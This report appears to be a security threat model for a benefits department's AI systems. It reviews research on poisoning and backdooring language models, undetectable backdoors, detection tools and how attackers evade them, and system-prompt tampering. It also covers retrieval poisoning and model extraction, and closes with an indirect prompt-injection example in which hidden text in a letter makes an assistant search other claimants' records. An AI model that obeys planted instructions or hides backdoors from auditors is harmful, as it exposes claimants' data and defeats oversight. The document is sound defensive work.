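Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish into the ordinary training text.

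The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

The trigger only made the model produce gibberish, a nuisance that users would notice. Souly and colleagues chose this effect because they could measure it without further training. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German also depended on the number of poisoned examples, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. The researchers did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

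In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made AI agents run an attacker's command. They poisoned only the web text used in the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When poison made up 0.1% of the text and the trigger was an ordinary phrase that users' own requests might contain, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it did so on only 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

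The 0.1% share is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 and used the rare string, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. This result is a reason not to assume that 250 documents would be enough for every backdoor an attacker might want.

It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in larger models, from 13.1% of prompts in their smallest to 92.7% in their largest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the reverse for a bias towards one company over its rival. After training on clean instruction data, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the bias, and a 709-million-parameter model kept under 15%. One possible reason, which neither team tested, is that later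 training contains plenty of ordinary text that could correct a general bias, but nothing that would activate a triggered command.

Attackers who want to make a model worse at everything need to poison a share of its training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoning increased a model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, on clean text. The relative increase was roughly Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. If the clean data grows tenfold, the attacker needs ten times as much poisoned data to keep ε the same.

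### Planting web pages and editing a small dataset

An outsider can try to plant documents by posting comments on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues estimated how many of these comments would end up in training data, using simulated comments to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of web pages had a comment system. The tools that turn web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13% of web pages.

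At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, which is plausible with automated posting. Planting 500,000 would take more than 350 million pages, so an attacker who relies on comments could not reproduce the most alarming result from Hu and colleagues. An attacker who owns popular websites might do better.

An attacker could plant web pages to corrupt the language model behind the benefits department's assistant, because the model's developer probably trained it on web text. But the attacker can't target one department this way, and may wait a year or more to find out whether the attack worked. The department can do little except ask the developer how it filters its data. If the planted pages create a backdoor in the model, the attacker can easily deliver the trigger, since anyone can write the department a letter.

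An insider can poison a model without using the web. Many organisations fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small set of their own examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They also cite an earlier attack in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative.

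A small dataset is easy for an insider to poison, but it is also one of the few that a department can check in full. Suppose the department fine-tunes its assistant on a file of 5,000 approved answers. An insider who can write to that file could add 100 or 250 examples in one upload, and all of them would reach the model. One person could read all 5,000 answers in about 83 hours, at a minute each, but nobody could read the 260 billion word fragments that trained the largest model in the 2025 study.

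### Weights and the people who train them

Someone who controls the training process can plant a backdoor in a model without poisoning any data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant one that no efficient test will find. In its example, a bank pays a supplier to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the supplier secretly sells applicants tiny changes to their details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

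One version of the proof applies to any model and uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that software can check. The supplier hides a check in the model that changes its decision if an application's small digits contain a valid signature. A tester who can only submit applications and read the decisions has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This assumes that nobody can forge the signatures and that the tester has realistic computing power. The guarantee does not cover a tester who can look inside the model.

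A stronger version holds even when testers can see the weights and the training data. The supplier uses the agreed method and data but rigs the random numbers that training starts from. Telling the rigged numbers from truly random ones would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple designs, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. The result is a serious warning about outsourced training, but it does not prove that a supplier could hide a backdoor in a modern language model from everyone who inspects its weights.

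A department that outsources training can test whether the delivered model is accurate, but an accurate model can still contain a backdoor. The department would also need some control over the training. For example, it could supply the random numbers used in training and require a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the agreed method. This takes considerably more computing, and it is much better suited to a supplier that only provides computing power than to one that designs the model. Further training by the department may not remove the signature backdoor. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor, but a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design around it.

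A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), shows how to remove some backdoors without finding them. The method relies on patterns in the true answers, which the attacker does not control. In a simplified example, the right answer is always four times the input, and a user wants the answer for 7 but fears that 7 is a trigger. She picks a random number, say 5, and enters 12 (7 + 5) and 5 into the model separately. The outputs are 48 and 20, and subtracting gives 28, the correct answer for 7, although the model never received a 7. The method needs no access to the weights, but it cannot guarantee removing a backdoor from a fraud model, because fraud follows no rule as neat as this.

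The proofs about hidden backdoors apply to whoever controls training, and a person who can only edit labels has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if a model can learn a trigger rule from poisoned labels, a defender can learn it too by repeating the attacker's training procedure. This requires the model's weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. Defenders rarely have such examples until after an attack, but the result is still a good reason to treat the outside labeller as less dangerous than the data scientists and supplier engineers, who can alter the training process or the weights directly.

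An outsider who cannot steal one of those people's logins could still tamper with a model before the department downloads it.

### The ByteDance intern

Insiders can also sabotage training simply to make it fail. In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sued a former doctoral intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages. Suing an intern for such a large sum is unusual in China, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

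The company accuses Tian of tampering with the code of an internal training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it shared out resources, according to TechNode (2024). It dismissed him that August. Yicai Global reports that Tian repeatedly denied the accusation and blamed another intern. No judgment seems to be public.

ByteDance said the tampering disrupted a research project but no official products. It also rejected rumours that the sabotage had cost millions of dollars and affected thousands of processors, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*. Even if the company's account is true, the sabotage continued for weeks among people who train models professionally. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so a team may spend a long time looking for a bug before it suspects a colleague.

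### Finding a backdoor in 2026

Detection tools improved during 2026, but none can prove that a language model has not been tampered with. How well they work depends mostly on what the defender can compare the model with.

Auditors are best placed to find a backdoor when they have the original model that the suspect one was made from. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared the two models' weights and translated the differences into ranked lists of words. Their best method put a word that revealed the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, they knew which word to look for, and a real auditor would have to spot it without that knowledge. An attacker who expects a comparison of weights can hide the backdoor from it, and other changes can hide a backdoor from methods that compare the models' behaviour on ordinary text.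 No single method they tested withstood both kinds of evasion.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as highly in a control model that had no backdoor. A department that used this method could therefore accuse someone of sabotage over harmless training data.

The task is much harder without the original model. In February, Microsoft (2026) released research on a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The company says the scanner uses three signals to flag backdoors with few false alarms, according to The Hacker News (2026). One idea behind it is that a poisoned model may repeat parts of its poisoned training data when allowed to write freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of that idea on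 a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, in which only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. The test covered a single backdoor and only part of the scanner's method, but it suggests that free writing alone is a weak signal.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to compare methods for recovering triggers. Three automatic search methods never found the planted trigger. Testing a long list of candidate words found it wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. They also noticed that some poisoned models became easier in general to push into breaking their safety rules, which could give a defender a reason to look more closely.

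Other tools monitor a running model for inputs that set off a backdoor. Researchers often score them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the detector always ranks a triggered input above a normal one. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), the best single signal scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on four models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every detector scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well. On harder backdoors, some of them scored close to 0.5, while a new method stayed close to 1.

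Most of these tools need access to the model's internals. If the benefits department rents its assistant through a provider's online service, only the provider can run them. They are also designed for language models, so the department would still need the subgroup tests for its fraud model.

### The system prompt

Editing a few lines of an assistant's system prompt changes the answers every user gets from then on, without retraining the model.

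On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One, from a baseball podcast, was about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, instructing the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic.

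xAI said its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised additional checks, public system prompts and a 24-hour monitoring team. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February. In both cases the claim that the change was unauthorised comes from xAI itself.

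Two months later Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed another instruction from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged toxic output (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). A company can therefore do itself much the same damage with a badly chosen instruction as a rogue employee can, so it needs to test what a new prompt does as well as check who wrote it.

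People noticed the change in May within hours because the answers were absurd. One of the 35 people who can change the benefits department's prompt on their own could add a line giving claimants 14 days to appeal when the law allows 30. The answers would look normal, and caseworkers might repeat the wrong deadline for months.

The department could catch this by comparing the live prompt with the approved copy every few minutes, and by asking the assistant a fixed set of questions every day. The 35 people must not be able to edit the approved copy or the program that makes the comparison. A rule that two people must approve each change would help only if the software enforced it.

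Outsiders who cannot steal a login can try prompt injection, in which the assistant treats text in a letter or other document as an instruction. This does not change the stored prompt.

### The retrieval store

A false document in the retrieval store can make an assistant give wrong answers even if nobody has changed the model or its prompt. The attacker has to get the assistant to retrieve the document and then rely on it over any others it retrieves.

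Getting a planted passage into the search results is often easier than getting it to change the final answer. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), planted passages appeared among the top ten search results 86% of the time in a collection of 100,000 passages and 74% of the time in one of 21 million. The attack's effect on the final answers fell more, by about 18 percentage points, perhaps because the genuine passages diluted it.

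Whether planted false documents change the assistant's answer depends on what else it retrieves. *TRIS* (2026) reports that one planted document per question never changed the answer in its test, while two succeeded 47% of the time and five 66%. Filtering the retrieved documents kept the success rate at 10% or below. *FORGE* (2026), which covers attacks on AI research agents, found that the planted documents' share of everything the agent retrieves matters more than their number, so each one has more effect in a small collection.

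This is a problem for a department's internal store, which may hold only one page on a given benefit rule. An administrator who falsifies that page also removes the true version, so the assistant has no correct version to compare with the false one. False notes from caseworkers should affect answers about individual claims more than answers about policy. An outsider's letters and attachments normally end up in that person's own file. They could mislead the assistant about a rule only if it searched claimants' letters when answering policy questions. The department can prevent this by keeping policy documents in a separate collection.

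A false page is also easier to repair than a poisoned model. Once somebody notices it, an administrator can restore the old version in minutes, with no retraining. Correcting the decisions caseworkers made in the meantime takes much longer, and the department can find those decisions only if its logs show which answers used that page.

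## Stealing or destroying models and data

A thief can copy a model or database without changing it, so the system keeps working and the theft can go unnoticed. An insider can often copy the files directly, while an outsider who can't break in has to send questions to the model and work out what it contains from the answers.

### The Google engineer who copied files for a year

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for the chips that train large AI models, and his job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the company's AI data centres. According to the indictment in *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (Department of Justice, 2024), he uploaded more than 500 of these files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He pasted text from each file into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded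 those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

Google's security was better than most public bodies could afford. Google limited these documents to staff who needed them, logged file transfers, and checked where people logged in against the doors they had opened with their badges. A colleague helped Ding get round the last check. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) describes footage of the colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

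Google first noticed him in December 2023, when he uploaded more files. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. This gave Google its first reason to search his network logs, where it found earlier uploads going back 19 months.

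In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He stole more than 2,000 pages covering chip designs and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former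 Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The August ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft still worked for a year, so that description offers little reassurance to organizations with less security than Google.

A data scientist in the benefits department would find theft easier than Ding did. A fraud-scoring model might take up only a few megabytes, small enough to attach to an email. A language model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a transfer of that size is much more likely to be noticed.

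Some insiders want information that their accounts do not give them. An OpenAI engineer arrested on 9 October 2026 is accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want AI companies to tighten employees' access to sensitive information. If the accusation is true, though, the engineer relied on access to a room, which a table of computer permissions would not show.

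### Copying a model by asking it questions

Model extraction means sending a model many queries and training a copy on its answers. For the simplest scoring models, an attacker can instead calculate the weights exactly.

Suppose a model looks at 50 details of a claim, x₁ to x₅₀, and gives a probability p that the claim is fraudulent. A common design, logistic regression, uses this formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀ + b

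The attacker chooses the details and sees p, so the only unknowns are the 50 weights and the constant b. Each query gives one equation, so 51 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all the unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues (2016) tried this on commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They used 1,485 queries, over about two and a half minutes, to copy a model on Amazon's service that predicted people's incomes.

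Claimants in the benefits department never see p, only whether an investigator contacts them, so a gang would have to look for tipping points. It could take a claim that passes, raise one detail until the claim is referred, and then keep halving the gap between the highest value that passed and the lowest that was referred. Ten claims would locate the tipping point to about one part in 1,000. Doing this for all 50 details would take about 500 claims, or five months for a gang that files one claim a month under each of 100 stolen identities.

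These figures assume an easy case for the gang. Many details are yes-or-no answers with no gap to halve, more complicated models need far more queries, and the department's random referrals will mislead the attacker. But the difference between 500 claims and 51 is a good reason not to print exact fraud scores on letters to claimants or show them on a caseworker's screen.

No known attack recovers all the weights of a large language model through queries. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of each of two small OpenAI models for under $20, and estimated that the same layer of a larger one would cost under $2,000. Attackers who want a whole model instead collect its answers and train their own model to imitate it. This method is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately on their own models.

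In February 2026, Anthropic described the largest known campaigns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach, so the pattern is visible only across many accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The same month, Google reported a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. The White House has also accused China of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

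The companies making these accusations compete with the developers they accuse, and their evidence comes mostly from their own account records. Still, the figures give a sense of scale. An outsider needed millions of exchanges to imitate some of Claude's abilities, whereas an insider who stole the model's weights would have all of them.

Public bodies are unlikely targets for distillation on this scale, because anyone who wants a good language model can rent the one behind a benefits assistant from its provider. This reasoning doesn't apply to the fraud model, which nobody sells.

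### Learning about people from a model

Some attackers want information about the people whose records were used to train a model more than they want the model. Anyone who can't open the training table has to infer what it contains, whether they are a caseworker, an outsider with query access or a thief with a copied model.

Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer details of the data behind them. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) started with a person's name and a small face recognition model. Their program repeatedly adjusted an image to raise the model's confidence that it showed that person. The resulting face was blurry, but the most skilled of the people they hired could use it to pick the person out of a line-up 95% of the time.

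The attack worked so well partly because each name in that model belonged to one person. A fraud model has only two categories, and working backwards from "fraudulent" would give a roughly average fraudulent claim that resembles nobody. In a more realistic attack on the benefits department, someone who knows a neighbour's fraud score and everything on her claim except whether she reported a disability could run the model once with "yes" and once with "no" and see which gives the right score. But a person with that much access can often just read the missing answer.

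Membership inference tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. The attacker trains a set of comparison models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model's answer resembles more.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri and colleagues (2017) tried to infer whether particular records of hospital stays in Texas had been used to train a model. They were right more than 70% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. Carlini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker can do a lot of harm by being nearly certain about a few people. On a standard set of small photographs, their attack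 identified 8.4% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others.

The benefits department trained its fraud model on the 50,000 past claims that investigators had checked, so anyone who can show that a neighbour's claim is in the training data learns that she was investigated.

Suppose the department has handled two million claims (an invented figure) and the attack works as well on claims as it did on photographs. The attack would correctly flag 4,200 of the 50,000 investigated claims and wrongly flag 1,950 of the other 1.95 million. About 68% of the flagged people would have been investigated, compared with 2.5% of claimants in general. A flag could therefore be used for gossip or blackmail, but it wouldn't prove that someone had been investigated. The attacker would also need each claimant's full record and the model's exact scores, which rules out most outsiders unless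 they have stolen the model.

These attacks do much worse against large language models, which see most of their training text only once or a few times. Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained many comparison models with up to a billion weights for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. In realistic conditions, their attack scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

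Language models repeat some of their training text word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to produce other text, and for about $200 they collected more than 10,000 passages from its training data, some with real people's contact details. If the benefits department fine-tuned a language model on case notes, somebody could try the same method to extract claimants' details. The weights contain no case notes if the assistant only looks them up in its retrieval store.

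### What a stolen fraud model gives away

The fraud model may contain some personal data. Certain older designs keep actual training records in the model file because they score a new claim by comparing it with stored ones. Anyone who copies such a file also copies some claimants' records.

For most fraud models the greater loss is the selection rules. Here is an invented example, much simpler than a real model, in which any claim that scores 60 or more goes to an investigator. A gang's usual false claim scores 70:

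| Detail of the false claim | Points |
|---|---|
| Address appears on another claim | 25 |
| Bank account opened in the last 90 days | 20 |
| Rent is exactly at the maximum the benefit covers | 15 |
| Phone number appears on another claim | 10 |
| **Total** | **70** |

With a copy of the model, the gang can test thousands of variations of a claim on a laptop without filing any of them. A new phone number lowers the score to 60, and the claim still goes to an investigator. Claiming £5 a week (£260 a year) less in rent lowers it to 55, and the claim gets through.

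The department can't get the stolen copy back. It can retrain its model, but training on similar data produces similar rules. Random selection of claims for investigation is the one check that the gang can't use the stolen model to evade. If investigators pick 2% of all claims at random, they will examine about 20 of every 1,000 false ones, however well the gang has prepared them.

Outsiders have studied a real model of this kind without stealing it. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for investigation, along with its training data. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender and command of Dutch. By changing one input at a time and watching the score, the journalists showed that the model rated some people as riskier for being women or parents,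 or for not speaking fluent Dutch.

This is the same procedure the gang would use, and it exposed unfair treatment that the people affected could not have seen themselves. Publishing which details a model uses and how it treats different groups gives the public much of what the journalists found, and helps a fraudster less than publishing the exact weights and threshold would.

### The contractors who deleted government databases

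The best-documented case of insiders destroying government data involves twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter. They worked for a contractor in Washington that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. The Record identifies the company as Opexus, whose products handle audits and public requests for government records. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into a government computer and had gone to prison.

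Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter stole data before they destroyed any. On 1 February 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, Muneeb asked his brother for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination. Sohaib looked it up in the agency's database and passed it on, and the same password opened the person's private email. Sohaib could read the password in plain text, whereas well-designed systems store only a scrambled version that even an administrator can't read. According to the department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, Muneeb also allegedly moved about 5,400 usernames and passwords to a computer he controlled, and prosecutors charged him with stealing tax records.

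The company then discovered Sohaib's criminal record and dismissed both men in an online meeting on 18 February, without first making sure that neither could still access its systems. Over the next several hours the brothers locked databases against changes and deleted about 96 of them. Their contents included sensitive investigative files and requests for government records. The Department of Justice alleges that about a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

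The AI tool played a small part. Instructions for clearing logs are easy to find with a search engine, and a person who could delete 96 databases might have worked out how to do it without help. Asking the tool probably hurt him more than it helped, because it gave prosecutors a timestamped record of what he was trying to hide.

Prosecutors charged both brothers with conspiring to damage a protected computer and to destroy government records. Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegally possessing a firearm. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The court has scheduled a sentencing hearing in the case for 16 December 2026, and no sentence for either brother appears to be public.

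Some of the data seems to be permanently lost. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that some agencies lost every records request they received between 14 and 18 February, and that another agency lost a month of requests. The shorter gap may mean that the last usable backup was from 14 February, but this is a guess. According to CyberScoop, Opexus has admitted several mistakes in hiring and dismissing the brothers, including background checks that missed warning signs.

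Outside attackers can destroy data too, and ransomware gangs regularly do so by encrypting files and demanding payment for the key. But they first have to get in, find the databases and gain the right to change them, which gives defenders some chances to notice. The Akhters had already done all of that in the course of their jobs. A ransomware gang also usually wants its victim to be able to recover the data, because it is selling the recovery, while a dismissed employee with a grudge has no such reason to leave the data recoverable.

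If someone did this to the benefits department, the labels would be the hardest thing to replace and the fraud model the easiest, because a program already retrains the model every night. If each of the 50,000 past investigations took three hours (an invented figure), they took 150,000 hours in total, or about 100 years of work for one investigator. According to the access table, the 12 data scientists and five administrators can change the labels, and presumably delete them. The department could rebuild the labels from the investigators' original decisions, but only if it keeps those decisions where the same 17 people can't reach them.

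### When the department only rents the model

Many public bodies hold no model weights. They pay a provider for access to a language model and build an assistant around it, as the benefits department does. Several of the attacks are then mainly a problem for the provider.

| Attack | Fraud model, which the department holds | Rented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The thief learns how the department selects claims | The provider loses its product; claimants' data is not in it unless the provider trained on it |
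| Extraction through queries | A gang learns roughly how the department selects claims | The copier imitates the provider's model |
| Inversion and membership inference | A claimant's details, or the fact that she was investigated, may come out | A risk to claimants only if the department fine-tuned the model on their records |
| Copying stored data | Training data and labels | Case files in the retrieval store, the system prompt and staff conversations |
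| Deletion | The model, the training data and the labels | The documents, settings and logs; the provider still has the model |

The last two rows matter as much for a rented model as for one the department owns. For an assistant that searches case files, they matter more than all the rows above them, because the retrieval store holds the claimants' full records in plain language.

Theft from the provider could still hurt the department indirectly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that once somebody copies a model's weights, the developer loses all control of the model, and whoever holds the copy can train away its safety measures. An attacker with a private copy of the model behind the assistant could also test thousands of letters with hidden instructions, unseen by the provider, until one works, and then post that one to the department.

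Renting also adds insiders, because some of the provider's employees may be able to read stored staff conversations. The department did not hire these employees and can't dismiss them, so it has to limit their access through the contract.

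## Outsiders and AI agents acting with insider access

Some attackers have an insider's access without being insiders. A thief may log in with a caseworker's password, pay the caseworker to run a search, or send a letter that makes her AI assistant run it. A security team that classes all of these as outside attacks records who meant harm but not what they could reach. AI agents are even harder to classify, because they have their own credentials and can do damage that nobody intended.

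### Stolen passwords

In May 2022, Sagar Singh and Nicholas Ceraolo used a police officer's stolen password to enter a US federal portal where police forces share intelligence. According to federal prosecutors in Brooklyn, Singh then wrote to a victim, quoting the victim's Social Security number and home address, and threatened to harm their family unless the victim handed over the logins to Instagram accounts. Both men pleaded guilty in 2024.

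Vetting the officer more thoroughly would not have prevented the searches, since the officer took no part in them. A second login check might well have stopped the thieves, but it would not stop an officer from misusing their own account. Stolen logins and misuse by staff look alike in a search log but need different safeguards. Stolen logins are far more common than corrupt staff and play a part in roughly a fifth of public administration breaches, according to Verizon.

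A thief rarely uses an account exactly as its owner does. Suppose a caseworker's login appears on an unfamiliar laptop and opens claims from a district she has never covered. Someone may have stolen the login, or she may just be helping another office, and a phone call to her would show which.

### Bribed and threatened staff

In 2023, two men working for the Chinese government tried to use the US tax agency, the IRS, against followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. According to the Justice Department, John Chen and Lin Feng wanted the agency to revoke the tax-exempt status of an organisation run by Falun Gong practitioners. They paid $5,000 to an undercover officer they believed was an IRS official and promised him $50,000 for opening an audit. Both men later pleaded guilty.

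A real official who took the money would have used his own login to do something his job allowed, so no login check would have detected it. He would have used his access to serve the outsiders' purpose, perhaps without caring about Falun Gong himself. Requiring a second person to agree that the audit is justified would be a suitable safeguard.

Bribing an insider can easily be profitable. If a gang has 200 false claims worth £5,000 each (invented figures), it can offer one of the benefits department's data scientists £50,000 and keep 95% of the proceeds.

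Threats work differently from bribes. A caseworker threatened by a gang has done nothing wrong until she gives in, and she may report the threat the same day if she trusts her employer to protect her. A department that treats staff as suspects whenever an outsider approaches them will hear about fewer of these approaches.

*I'm Sorry Dave* judges that the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a foreign intelligence service. It also notes that most known insiders turned against their employer after joining. Hiring checks will therefore miss most of them, although some people are already deceiving their employer when they join.

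### The contractor who was really someone else

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs abroad under false identities, mostly to earn money for the government. One of these schemes involved a contract with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a US citizen living in Maryland, got a job as a software developer with a Virginia technology company in 2023. The company checked his identity documents on a video call and assigned him to a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contract for software that several government bodies used to manage sensitive national defence information. It sent him a laptop, and the FAA approved him for an identity card that gives access to government buildings and systems. Vong then installed remote-access software on the laptop so that a man in Shenyang, China, could do the job.

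The Justice Department prosecuted the case as part of its campaign against North Korean IT workers. It found that Vong had obtained jobs at 13 or more companies in this way. The companies paid him over $970,000. In December 2025 a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison.

The identity check correctly confirmed who Vong was, but nobody checked whether he was the person doing the work each day. Better document checks would not have helped, but banning unapproved remote-access software might have, as might asking him to explain the previous week's code on an unannounced video call.

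These workers' intentions are hard to judge. Most seem to want wages, and some do the job competently. But the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' code and demanded money for it, and a worker who answers to a foreign government can get new instructions at any time. A threat model should therefore rate such a worker by the access their account has, and assume the worst about how they might use it.

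The benefits department would be poorly placed to notice. Its supplier hires the 30 engineers, and all the department ever sees is 30 accounts.

### Compromised suppliers

In December 2024 the US Treasury disclosed that hackers had broken into staff workstations and read unclassified documents. They got in through remote-support software sold by a company called BeyondTrust, after obtaining a digital key that the company used to secure the service. The Treasury blamed a group backed by the Chinese state, but China denied the accusation.

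The access belonged to the supplier, and none of its employees had to do anything disloyal. To the Treasury, the connection looked like technical support. Such harm can also spread beyond one customer, because a supplier's key or product may give access to the systems of everyone who buys from it.

Attackers can also compromise a supplier's software through the individual developers who build it. NCSC-IE describes a 2025 campaign in which the Lazarus Group, which Western governments link to North Korea, published malicious software packages in public code libraries. Its members then posed as recruiters and set developers coding tests that required installing those packages. A developer who took the test on a work laptop could have infected the employer's software, and might be reluctant to report it because doing so would reveal the job search.

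Vetting alone can't solve this problem. A public body can also limit what each supplier's connection reaches, keep the connection switched off when nobody needs support, and make sure someone on staff knows how to cut it off at night.

### Borrowing permissions through an assistant

An outsider can also use an employee's access through indirect prompt injection, which doesn't require stealing, buying or faking anything. The attacker puts instructions into a document that the employee's AI assistant will later read. The assistant runs with the employee's permissions, so if it follows the instructions, it does so as that employee.

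Suppose a claimant sends the benefits department a letter that includes a paragraph in tiny white type, with instructions to find details of other claims at the same address. A caseworker asks an AI assistant to summarise the letter, and the assistant follows the hidden instructions and searches for those claims. The claimant could not have run that search, but the case-management system allows it because the assistant is using the caseworker's access.

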